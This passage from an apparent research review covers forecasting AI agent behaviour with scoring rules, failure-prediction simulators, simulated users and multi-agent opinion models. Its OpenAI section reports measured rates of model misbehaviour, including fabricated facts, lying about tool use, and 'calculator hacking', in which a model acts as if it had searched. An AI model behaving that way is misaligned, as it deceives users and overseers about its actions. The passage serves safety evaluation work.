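|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lost | 10% | 0.980 | 0.490 | 4.605 | 1.204 |
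| Data survive | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| Expected score | | **0.098** | 0.130 | 0.470 | **0.441** |

The 1% forecast has the better expected Brier score, but the 30% forecast has the better expected log score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this kind of disagreement between proper scores.

The two scores measure the size of an error differently. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier score of $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on the forecast, and only through the difference between $p$ and $q$ in percentage points. The 1% forecast is off by 9 points and the 30% forecast by 20. A forecast of 19% would also be off by 9 points, so it would get the same expected Brier score as the 1% forecast.

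The expected log score depends on the ratios between forecast and true probabilities. If the true risk is 10%, a 1% forecast is ten times too low and a 30% forecast is three times too high. The 1% forecast has about the same expected log score as a 33% forecast. A forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score (0.100) than the 30% forecast, but its expected log score is infinite.

Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that if two forecasts are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, the Brier score rates them equally on average, while the log score favours the one closer to 50%. The spherical score, a less common proper score, favours the more confident one. Machete also showed that the Brier and log scores can favour different forecasts when the one closer to 50% has a slightly larger error. The proof covers errors smaller than the probability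 of the rarer outcome, such as those of the 1% and 19.5% forecasts here. The 30% forecast is outside that range, but the table shows the same disagreement.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) concludes that when no forecast is perfect, evaluators need an additional measure of quality to decide which is better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the choice of scoring rule as an expression of what the evaluator values. Someone who picks the log score cares most about precision for probabilities near 0 and 1, while someone who picks the Brier score cares more evenly about precision across the whole range.

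If someone will act on the forecast, the decision they face can determine which score to use. Suppose a tester does a real run whenever the predicted risk is above 5%. If the true risk is 10%, the 30% forecast leads to the right decision and the 1% forecast to the wrong one. If real runs are so expensive that the threshold is 20%, the reverse is true. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends a score that reflects the actual consequences of a wrong forecast when these are known. It also recommends choosing the score and telling the forecasters before looking at the data, so that nobody can later pick a score that favours a preferred forecaster.

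### DreamTest

DreamTest, a learned simulator built by Xu and colleagues, predicts which configurations a trained agent will fail in. Each configuration is a test case, such as a layout of parked cars, the starting position of a humanoid robot's joints, or the shape of a road. DreamTest provides the most detailed test so far of forecasts that only need to rank cases.

It learns from the log that the agent's own training left behind. During its training it sees recorded history, and at each step it predicts the next observation, the reward, the agent's next action, whether the run ends, and whether that ending is a failure. To judge a new configuration, it generates several rollouts from the configuration alone, without using the real simulator or the agent. The failure score is

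$$s(c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} S_{k,t-1}\,\hat d_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}$$

where $K$ is the number of rollouts. $S_{k,t-1}$ is the predicted probability that rollout $k$ is still going after step $t-1$, $\hat d_{k,t}$ is the probability that it then ends at step $t$, and $\hat y_{k,t}$ is the predicted chance that such an ending is a failure. Each failure prediction therefore counts in proportion to how likely the run is to end at that step.

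Xu and colleagues checked how closely the rollouts follow real runs in their actions, their path and their length:

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: $R^2$ | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Path: error after 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Path: error if nothing changed after the start | 1.29 | 1.96 | 1.03 |
| Path: error of the average training run | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
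| Length: rank correlation with real runs | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average action. The predicted actions are fairly accurate, though less so in DonkeyCar, where the agent steers from camera images. The predicted paths are weaker. On Humanoid and DonkeyCar, their error is only 8 or 9% smaller than the error from predicting the average training run for every configuration. The low correlation for run length on Humanoid means little, because 93% of its runs last until the time limit.

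Even so, the rollouts help to rank configurations by risk. The next table gives DreamTest's AUPRC when it simulates different amounts of the run. It also gives the AUPRC of a version with no rollouts, a direct classifier that predicts failure from the trained simulator's internal representation of the configuration.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (the failure rate) | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.115 |
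| One imagined step | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| A quarter of the full horizon | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Half the full horizon | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Full horizon | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Full horizon, one rollout only | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Direct classifier | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |

The rise in score from one imagined step to the full horizon exaggerates the benefit of simulating whole runs. Xu and colleagues trained the failure prediction only on the last step of each recorded run, so when they cut a rollout short, the model has to judge a half-finished run, a kind that was rare in its training data. On Humanoid, a single imagined step gives 0.080, while the direct classifier gets 0.205 from the starting position alone, so the starting position already contained information that the one-step prediction failed to use.

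The direct classifier is the fairer comparison because it learned from the same data. Imagining the run gives more than twice the classifier's AUPRC on DonkeyCar, a modest and barely significant gain on Parking (p = 0.049), and no detectable difference on Humanoid. These results fit the tasks, since the humanoid's falls depend largely on how it is standing at the start, while a car stays on the road or leaves it depending on how the agent handles each bend.

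How we read an outcome from a rollout also matters. On Parking, the formula above gave 0.156. From the same rollouts, Xu and colleagues got 0.062 using only the failure prediction at the final imagined step, and 0.039 using the highest prediction at any step.

Longer forecasts can help an agent less than shorter ones. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, a web agent completed 72.7% of tasks without forecasts, 74.1% with forecasts up to its next subgoal, and 71.1% with forecasts of the entire remaining run. These figures measure how much the forecasts helped the agent, not how accurate they were, but the paper suggests that errors may build up in the longer forecasts.

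#### Outdated labels

Agents change during training, so a log may record a failure that the finished agent would avoid. Earlier evaluations of similar methods treated the recorded outcomes as correct. Xu and colleagues reran the configurations with the final agent, and the outcome changed for 2.0% of them on Parking, 7.9% on Humanoid and 10.0% on DonkeyCar.

The figure for Parking is small, but failures there are rare. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 configurations, of which 2.6%, or about 118, had failed the first time. When rerun, 71 of these passed, so about 60% of the failures that a forecaster would have had to find were gone. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since Xu and colleagues reran each configuration only once and outcomes can vary between runs.

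With the new labels, DreamTest's AUPRC on Parking fell from 0.156 to 0.120. The failure rate also fell, from 2.6% to 1.4%, so DreamTest went from 6 times the score of a random ranking to almost 9 times. Differences in failure rate also make AUPRC values hard to compare between tasks. DreamTest still had the highest average on all three tasks with the new labels, beating the best older method by 97%, 12% and 39%, although the lead on Humanoid wasn't significant.

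#### Is a ranking enough?

Xu and colleagues argue that a simulator used this way only has to rank the risky configurations first, without reproducing every state or the exact time of failure. On DonkeyCar, an imagined car sometimes drives on after the real one would have crashed. This lowers the failure scores towards zero but can leave their order unchanged. They also trained DreamTest on extra failures, so they don't treat its score as a probability.

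The argument holds for DreamTest's purpose, because the real simulator checks every configuration that DreamTest selects. The best version of DreamTest averages ten trained simulators. Out of 50 selected configurations, it found 14.5 new failures on Parking, 21.5 on Humanoid and 12.2 on DonkeyCar, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best competing methods. The gap on Humanoid could be due to chance. Random selection found 0.5 on Parking.

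To estimate how often the agent fails from these scores, testers would first have to run a random sample of configurations for real and work out what failure rate each score corresponds to. Testers who follow a good ranking can also find the same failure repeatedly. When Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic search on DonkeyCar, 33.0 of the 36.8 failures in an average test were exact copies of failures already in the log.

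### Predicting rates of misbehaviour at OpenAI

Developers about to release a model need to know how often it will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A grading model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as fabricating facts or lying about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of bad responses as their forecast. After the release, they applied the same grading to about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4.

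Unlike the other forecasts here, this one uses responses from the candidate model itself, and each test replays a single response to a recorded history rather than a whole run. Using the candidate model avoids errors from a separate behaviour model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

The forecasts were scored in three ways. The simplest was whether they correctly predicted if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as hate or violence, they were right in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts based on a standard set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of 13.

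The size of an error was the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of half the real rate and a forecast of twice the real rate both had an error of 2. Adding half an occurrence to each count first prevented a rate of zero from making the ratio infinite. Most errors were below a factor of 5, but "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 responses, compared with a forecast of 1.7).

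For their formal tests they used a log score. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs in $k$ of $N$ responses and the forecast rate is $p$, the score per response is

$$-\frac{k}{N}\log p-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\log(1-p)$$

This is the log score from above, averaged over responses that all get the same forecast. It is proper, but errors on common misbehaviour affect it much more than errors on rare misbehaviour. The rate of fabricated facts was 322.3 per 100,000 and the forecast was 127.2, too low by a factor of 2.5. For extremist content, the rate was 4.6 and the forecast was 1.3, too low by a factor of 3.5. Yet relative to a perfect forecast, the error on fabricated facts worsens the log score about 40 times as much as the error on extremist content. With the Brier score, it would be about 3,500 times as much. An evaluator who worries about rare but serious misbehaviour would learn more from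 the ratios between actual and forecast rates.

On average, the forecasts had a slightly worse log score than the assumption that each rate would stay as it was for the previous model, though they scored better for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They did better when rates changed substantially. Among the 11 kinds whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had the smaller ratio error for 8. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and observed rates was 0.91. That is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and the correlation would be the same if every forecast were too low by the same factor.

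Williams and colleagues evaluated forecasts that they had finalized before looking at the real outcomes but after the release, because they had improved their method in the meantime. They later corrected errors in the rates they compared their forecasts with, and they don't treat the final advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmed.

To find out where the errors came from, they had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own real conversations. The rates still differed from the real ones, which they attribute to differences between the test setup and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A behaviour model would also have errors from such differences, and would add its own errors in predicting the agent.

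The problem is worse for agents that use tools, because the files and services they rely on keep changing. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, then asked another model to pick the real ending from a pair of one real and one simulated. At first, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator had access to the original conversation, the code as it had been, past tool responses and read-only network services.

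### Simulated users

Errors in the environment can also change how often an agent succeeds. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. The study compared 31 of these simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, always with the same agent.

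The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated users made the agent look better than it was. They gave more information at the start, stayed polite and rarely pushed back. In a task about returning an air purifier, the simulated user finished in 3 turns, while a person took 8 and gave details only when asked. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because these models followed their instructions badly.

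They scored the agreement with a version of expected calibration error. They sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates in each:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two $\hat p$ are the success rates with simulated users and with people. The usual version sorts runs by their forecast probability, but this comparison has only two sets of outcomes and no forecast probabilities. The bins matter because errors with opposite signs would partly cancel in a single overall rate. In a similar study of customers in the United States, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better on moderate ones.

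Even groups of people don't agree perfectly. Zhou and colleagues compared their three groups of participants and found an error of 0.081. As a simulated user, GPT-4o came fairly close, with an error of 0.096, while GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.172. Instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like real customers made it less polite, as intended, but raised its error from 0.18 to 0.29 on a set of 50 tasks.

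All of these figures depend on how the evaluator decides whether a run succeeded. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. But the participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. A forecaster could therefore predict the result of the check perfectly and still be wrong about whether the customer got what they wanted.

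If simulated users raised every agent's success rate by the same amount, they would still rank the agents correctly. *GAUGE* (2026) found that evaluations with simulated users rank agents well overall but are unreliable when two agents are nearly equal, as they often are when a developer chooses between two versions. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

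## Does better prediction of single actions give better prediction of runs?

Better prediction of single actions often gives better prediction of runs, but not reliably. In experiments that scored the same behaviour models on both, a large improvement in predicting the next action usually came with a smaller improvement in rollouts, and small improvements often didn't carry over. In a few cases, the model with the better one-step score produced the worse rollouts.

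The deletion example has already given one such disagreement. The model that added a harmless "read" to every run had an infinite log loss but the right rate of data loss. The scores can also disagree when both models give reasonable probabilities at every step. Suppose a group of agents discusses a proposal in rounds. In each round, an agent that disagrees switches to agreeing with probability 5%, and an agent that agrees switches back with probability 1%. The share that agrees settles at 5/(5+1), or 83%, where the two flows balance. Two behaviour models get these probabilities wrong:

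| | Disagree → agree | Agree → disagree | Per-action accuracy | Log loss | Share agreeing in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 5% | 1% | 98.3% | 0.080 | 83% |
| Equal-rates model | 3% | 3% | 98.3% | 0.088 | 50% |
| Fast-switching model | 20% | 4% | 98.3% | 0.109 | 83% |

The accuracy and log loss are measured on a real group that has already settled. All three models have the same accuracy because they always give "no change" the highest probability. The equal-rates model has a better log loss than the fast-switching model, but its rollouts end with half the group agreeing instead of 83%. Its two switching probabilities are each off by only two percentage points, but both errors reduce agreement. The fast-switching model makes both switches four times too likely, which leaves the long-run share unchanged. It would still greatly overestimate how often agents change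 their minds.

### Forecasting the opinions of groups

Itkin tested this on 9,455 recorded runs from a public dataset. In each run, 32 agents based on the same language model discussed one question for eight rounds. A network of positive and negative relationships connected them, and after each round every agent either agreed or disagreed with a statement. The data cover four language models and 60 questions, of which 40 have a correct answer and 20 are matters of opinion.

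The behaviour models were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into the probability that an agent will agree in the next round. All the models compared here used the agent's current opinion, its initial opinion, the round number and the group's average opinion. Some also used the numbers of neighbours with positive and negative relationships to the agent, and those neighbours' opinions. The largest models also used the opinions of the agent and its neighbours from the previous two rounds.

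Itkin computed the one-step score as log loss on recorded history, with 18 questions that were not used to fit the models. For the rollout score, each model started from the real initial opinions and generated all eight rounds 200 times. The group's average opinion ranges from −1, when everyone disagrees, to 1, when everyone agrees. The rollout error is the absolute difference between the average real opinion and the average predicted opinion, averaged over rounds. An error of 0.1 corresponds to five percentage points in the share of agents that agree.

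The table shows how much each change to the inputs reduced the two errors, with 95% intervals in brackets. Negative numbers mean the change made the forecast worse. In the harder test, both the questions and the type of network were new. The models had learned from networks with positive and negative relationships and had to forecast groups on grids with no negative relationships.

| Change to the inputs | Test | Reduction in log loss (nats) | Reduction in rollout error |
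|---|---|---|---|
| Add neighbours' numbers and opinions | New questions | 0.152 (0.137 to 0.168) | 0.032 (0.019 to 0.047) |
| | New questions and networks | 0.141 (0.122 to 0.164) | 0.024 (−0.006 to 0.056) |
| Then add two past rounds | New questions | 0.012 (0.009 to 0.015) | −0.0005 (−0.007 to 0.005) |
| | New questions and networks | 0.010 (0.006 to 0.016) | 0.008 (−0.004 to 0.019) |
| Average neighbours' opinions instead of adding them up | New questions | 0.006 (0.003 to 0.008) | −0.003 (−0.011 to 0.005) |
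| | New questions and networks | 0.003 (−0.008 to 0.015) | −0.025 (−0.042 to −0.011) |

On new questions, information about neighbours cut log loss by 42%, from about 0.36 to 0.21 nats, but cut the rollout error by only 10%, from about 0.33 to 0.29. Giving the model only the neighbours' numbers made almost no difference, so the benefit came from their opinions.

Past opinions reliably improved one-step prediction but did not clearly improve rollouts. The intervals for rollouts include zero, so the data are compatible with a small benefit or a small loss. Averaging neighbours' opinions, which Itkin calls normalisation, had no clear effect on log loss in the harder test but made the rollouts worse. Someone who looked only at the one-step scores would have rated the versions with and without averaging about equally.

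The rollout results also depended more on which questions were in the test. Itkin repeated the neighbour comparison with five other random divisions of the questions. Log loss clearly improved every time, but rollouts clearly improved in only two of the five divisions when the questions were new, and in none when both the questions and the networks were new. However, when he gave all the models information about the questions and the agents' assigned personalities, neighbour information clearly improved rollouts in the harder test, by 0.031.

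#### A case where the scores moved in opposite directions

For agents based on Llama-3.1-8B and discussing matters of opinion, neighbour information helped both scores on the familiar types of network. On the new networks, it lowered log loss but made the rollouts worse:

| Llama agents, new opinion questions and networks | Log loss | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|
| No information about other agents | 0.224 | 0.171 |
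| Group average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Group average and neighbours | 0.145 | 0.531 |

The three models' ranking on single actions was reversed on whole runs. The model that best predicted single actions was off by about 27 percentage points in the share of agents that agreed, while the model that predicted them worst was off by about 9.

Itkin highlighted this case after seeing the results because the reversal was so clear, and it covers only six questions, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often. He compared models with and without neighbour information in 16 combinations of language model, question type and test. Adding neighbour information improved log loss in all 16 and rollout error in 14. This case is one of the two exceptions, and in the other, rollout error rose only from 0.211 to 0.212.

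Comparing log losses across different target agents is even less informative. Among the eight neighbour models tested on new questions, the one for Qwen agents on matters of opinion had the highest log loss, 0.302, and the lowest rollout error, 0.127. Because log loss includes the agents' randomness, a high value may mean the agents are hard to predict individually, even though their average is easy to predict.

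### Past opinions in a rollout

In a rollout, a model that uses past opinions has to use the ones it generated. An input that improves a one-step forecast can therefore also carry the model's errors into later rounds.

Itkin saw signs of this in new runs he collected with groups of 16 and 64 agents. He fitted models on four old statements and tested them, unchanged, on 20 new ones. For agents based on Gemma, adding opinions from two past rounds improved log loss by 0.020 nats but raised the rollout error by 0.015. For agents based on Qwen, it improved log loss by 0.007 nats and lowered the rollout error by 0.019. In the Gemma forecasts, the past opinions the model had generated pushed its rollouts further towards agreement. When he supplied the real opinions from the first three rounds instead, the model with past opinions predicted the following rounds better than the model without them.

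The training runs had only three updates, which left another problem that one-step scores couldn't detect. Where no opinion from two rounds earlier existed, the model used the initial opinion instead. Throughout the training data, "opinion two rounds ago" and "initial opinion" were therefore the same number. If the fitted weights on them are $a_2$ and $a_0$, only the sum matters:

$$a_0\,s(0)+a_2\,s(0)=(a_0+c)\,s(0)+(a_2-c)\,s(0)$$

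Here $s(0)$ is the agent's initial opinion and $c$ can be any number. Moving weight from one input to the other doesn't change any prediction on the recorded runs, so infinitely many models have the same log loss. After the third update the two inputs can differ, and these models then produce different rollouts. The fitting method selects one of them based on small weights, a criterion unrelated to how the agents behave later. Longer training runs would separate the two inputs.

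To check the contrast between Gemma and Qwen, Itkin fixed the models and the analysis in advance and collected 192 runs on 24 more statements. This time, adding past opinions had no clear effect on rollouts from the start for either set of agents. So the most direct reversal in his new experiments did not replicate, although the new data don't rule it out.

Past opinions did help with Qwen when the forecast began after three observed rounds, lowering the squared error of the average opinion by 11.8% and the CRPS, a proper score for the whole distribution, by 7.3%. But a much simpler model used those three rounds to estimate only the two switching probabilities described in the opening example, and its squared error for Qwen was 0.0135, compared with 0.144 for a neighbour model adjusted to the same rounds. For Gemma, neither of these two models was reliably better. Adding detail to a model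 can therefore improve its predictions and still leave them less accurate than those of a very simple model.

#### How far the results go

All of these experiments come from a preprint by a single author. The agents gave yes-or-no opinions in a fixed number of rounds, which is much simpler than using tools to finish a task. In the public data, each combination of question and network had only two to four real runs, so the average of those runs is uncertain.

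In the new experiments, Itkin initially used absolute error to compare the average forecast with a single real run. Absolute error isn't a proper score for averages. If nine runs in ten end with everyone agreeing (+1) and one with everyone disagreeing (−1), the true average is 0.8. A forecast of 0.8 has an expected absolute error of 0.36, while a wrong forecast of 1 has only 0.20. With squared error, the true average does better, at 0.36 against 0.40. Itkin rescored those experiments with squared error and CRPS and found the same contrast between Gemma and Qwen. The problem doesn't apply in the same way to the public data, where he averaged the real runs before comparing them with the forecast.

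### Passing on controlled inputs

Rollouts of a behaviour model take little compute, but the real runs needed to check them may not. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari placed 17 agents on a circle for 100 steps, so each real run took 1,700 calls to a language model. At every step, each agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to move forward, stay or move back, with no instruction to gather in one place.

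Whether the groups gathered depended on how the program described the positions. One description gave six summary numbers, called moments. The other two gave a 24-bin histogram, one labelling each bin by its centre and the other by its two edges. At both positive step sizes, all groups based on GPT-5.4 mini gathered when they read moments, and none did when they read histograms. The pattern reversed for groups based on Claude Haiku 4.5 at the larger step size.

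Ezaki and colleagues also measured how single agents responded when all the others stood close together at various positions on the circle. Claude agents that read moments tended to move towards the others, yet their groups didn't gather. The direction of single responses therefore wasn't enough to predict the outcome of a run.

The researchers then fitted a behaviour model for each description, using GPT's responses, and planned to test the models at four levels:

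1. Does the pattern of responses to a given arrangement of agents hold up when the same arrangement is measured again in a separate batch?
2. Does the model predict responses to controlled arrangements that it didn't see during fitting?
3. Do the training data cover the arrangements that real groups produce, and did similar arrangements in the training data get consistent responses?
4. Does the model predict new runs of real groups when it generates every action itself?

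A model had to pass each level before the researchers paid to test it at the next. All three models met the criteria for unseen controlled arrangements, but only the moments model reached the fourth level.

The model for histograms labelled by bin centres failed at the third level. None of the 36 test arrangements, which resembled those from real groups, had adequate support in the training data. In some cases, agents had moved in all the similar training examples but mostly stayed in the test arrangement. In others, the similar examples showed conflicting responses.

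The model for histograms labelled by bin edges failed for a different reason. Every arrangement from the groups had an exact match in the training data, so a simple check for unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged any of them. But among 1,430 arrangements with 16 other agents, 64.4% had neighbours in the training data across which the agent's behaviour varied too much. Another 30.3% had neighbours in which the agent mostly moved, where the model needed examples of it staying. Only 5.3% had adequate support. The variation could come from missing inputs, too few repeated measurements or changes in the language model over time.

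Ezaki and colleagues stopped work on both histogram models at this point, so nobody knows how accurate the models' rollouts would have been. The third-level results give good reason to expect trouble, but they don't include a measured forecast failure.

The moments model had an error that did not show up in its controlled tests. In arrangements taken from real groups, it often gave staying a probability between 4% and 24% when the agents had always moved. Agents do tend to stay when the others form two equal, opposite groups, but the model also predicted some staying in arrangements without this balance. The researchers added a rule to separate balanced arrangements from the rest, then froze the revised model and collected 44 new runs with 55,600 calls.

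Here too, predictions of actions improved much more than predictions of the outcome. The revised model's average error in predicting how often agents moved was 5.7 percentage points lower than the original's. Its error in predicting how closely the group had gathered at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.013 lower. Both improvements were clear on average, but some individual forecasts got worse.

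#### Forecasts for self-driving cars

Researchers working on self-driving cars met a similar problem earlier. A self-driving car needs forecasts of where nearby vehicles will go, and researchers usually score these by displacement error, the distance between predicted and recorded positions. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Wu et al., 2023) found that accuracy on fixed recordings could differ considerably from how well a car drove when it used the forecasts. The forecasts influence how the car drives, and other drivers react to its driving. A recording doesn't include those reactions, so scoring forecasts against it doesn't show how well they work in traffic that responds to the car.

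Displacement error already covers a whole stretch of predicted path, so scoring several steps at once doesn't solve this problem. The driving results also measure how useful a forecast is to a car's planner, rather than how closely a rollout resembles a real run. An accurate forecast can still make the car drive worse if it arrives too late.

### The best inputs for individuals and for groups

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) report both one-step and rollout scores in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*. They simulated networks of 48 agents that judged medical statements, such as that a drug treats asthma, as correct, incorrect or neither. Each agent gave an initial answer, then saw a summary of its neighbours' answers in each of ten further rounds. In half of the 2,560 runs, all the agents used the same general-purpose Llama model. In the other half, the networks also included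 versions trained for fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics.

The researchers fitted four behaviour models with different inputs:

- the agent's current belief
- the current belief and the shares of the whole group holding each belief
- the current belief and the shares among the agent's neighbours
- the same neighbour information, plus the agent's assigned role and underlying language model

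To score individual predictions, they gave each model the real beliefs from the second-to-last round and asked it to predict each agent's final belief. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 100% for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth. They then let the models generate their own rollouts and compared the consensus in each round (the share of agents that hold the most common belief) with the real consensus.

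In groups with specialist models, the best predictor of individual beliefs used the agent's role and language model. Its MCC was 82.2% to 87.9%, compared with 78.5% to 85.1% for the model that used only the current belief. The best predictor of consensus used the shares for the whole group. Its agreement with the real consensus was 91.5% to 92.9%, compared with 73.4% to 75.9% for the current-belief model. Adding the agent's role and language model didn't improve the consensus predictions.

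The ranking changed because consensus doesn't depend on which agents hold a belief. If a forecast swaps the beliefs of a chemist and a mathematician, it gets both individuals wrong but the level of consensus exactly right. Knowing the agents' identities helps a forecast avoid such swaps, but avoiding them doesn't improve the consensus score.

The disagreement between the two scores was modest. The neighbour models, including the one that best predicted individuals, were about one to three percentage points behind the best consensus forecast and far ahead of the model that used only the current belief. Choosing a model by its individual score would have given a good consensus forecast, though not the best one.

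High scores can also reflect an easy task. When all the agents had the same language model and the same role, they started in complete agreement and mostly stayed there. The model that used only the current belief reached about 92% agreement on consensus. With random roles, its score fell to around 80%, while the model with group shares stayed at about 95%. The roles made individual agents change their beliefs more and reverse direction more often, but had no clear effect on how much consensus changed over the run. A forecaster could miss many of those reversals and still predict consensus well.

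### The right average from the wrong individuals

A good forecast for a group doesn't imply good forecasts for its members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate people, so the models are the forecasters and people are the target. It repeated an earlier experiment in which people on a network played the Prisoner's Dilemma over many rounds. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if only the neighbour cooperated, and nothing if the neighbour defected.

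Nine open-weight language models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average was closest to the human data. Like the people, the simulated players cooperated less after the first rounds and then settled at a fairly stable level. The individual players were much less alike. For each player, the researchers calculated the share of rounds in which they cooperated:

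| | People: mean | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: mean | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

In every condition, people differed more from one another than the simulated players did, although the gap was small on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. The simulated players also differed from people in how they responded to whether their neighbours had cooperated. The spread among simulated players stayed narrow when the models were given varied temperatures or different personalities, and a second language model showed the same pattern.

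The difference matters to someone interested in unusual players. If both distributions were roughly normal, about 6% of the people but only 0.3% of the simulated players would cooperate in less than 10% of rounds on the grid with fixed neighbours. A simulation with the correct mean but that narrow a spread would still miss most of these players.

The match in group behaviour is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the language model for that match. Even so, the model's average cooperation rate on the grid with fixed neighbours was 7.7 percentage points too low. Real and simulated cooperation levels over time had a correlation of 0.61, but their round-to-round changes had a correlation of only 0.28.

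Replacing 20% of the simulated players with ones that chose at random brought some of these figures closer to the human data. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the correlation over time rose from 0.62 to 0.74. But the simulated players still didn't respond to their neighbours as people do. Tuning a simulation to match the human totals can therefore improve the group score without correcting the rules that produce individual actions.

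### When the two kinds of score agree

Lower expected log loss means a lower KL divergence between real and predicted runs. But people usually want to forecast one feature of a run, such as how many agents agree, and in the equal-rates model that forecast can get worse even as expected log loss falls.

Better prediction of single actions is most likely to give better prediction of runs when a new input adds information that strongly affects the agents' choices, and when rollouts stay in situations like those in the recorded runs. Both conditions held in Itkin's test on new questions, where the new input was neighbours' opinions. When the networks changed as well, one-step prediction improved almost as much, but the improvement in rollouts became uncertain.

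Small gains in log loss are a poor basis for choosing between models. Using past opinions improved log loss by 0.012 nats per agent per round. Even if a model's remaining error were that small, it would add up to about 3 nats over 32 agents and eight rounds. At that size, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit on the error in the predicted probability of any outcome.

Scores for single actions and whole runs are also likely to differ when a model relies on inputs it must generate itself, or when the outcome depends on a balance between opposing actions. Averaging over many agents or runs can make the scores differ too, because individual errors can cancel.

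One-step log loss is still a quick way to rule out models that ignore obviously useful information. Evaluators should then compare the remaining models' rollouts on the feature they care about and include a simple baseline, such as one that estimates only how often agents switch. Before running the real agents many more times, they should also check the situations in those rollouts against the training data, as Ezaki and colleagues did.

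A good result in this comparison shows only that the model can predict that feature. Anyone using the same rollouts to find which action caused a failure would have to test the predicted actions separately.

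## Which scores notice the errors that matter for safety?

A forecast of an agent's run can get a harmful event wrong in four ways:

- It misses the event: the agent does harm that the forecast doesn't contain.
- It raises a false alarm: the forecast contains harm that the agent doesn't do.
- It gets the timing wrong: the harm happens earlier or later than predicted.
- It gets the severity wrong: the harm is larger or smaller than predicted, or easier or harder to undo.

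Forecast A in the deletion example misses the event because it has the agent back up the file before deleting it. A forecast would be a false alarm if it had the agent delete the file first in a run where the agent actually backs it up first. A forecast with three extra "read" actions before the deletion predicts the loss three steps late. A forecast in which the agent moves the file to a trash folder instead of deleting it understates the severity, because someone could still restore the file. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a harmless error, in which the forecast leaves out "verify".

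| Error in the forecast | Per-action accuracy | Matching prefix | Damerau similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed event (forecast A) | 83% | 2 | 0.83 |
| False alarm | 83% | 2 | 0.83 |
| Loss three steps late | 83% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Trash instead of deletion | 83% | 2 | 0.83 |
| "Verify" left out | 83% | 4 | 0.83 |

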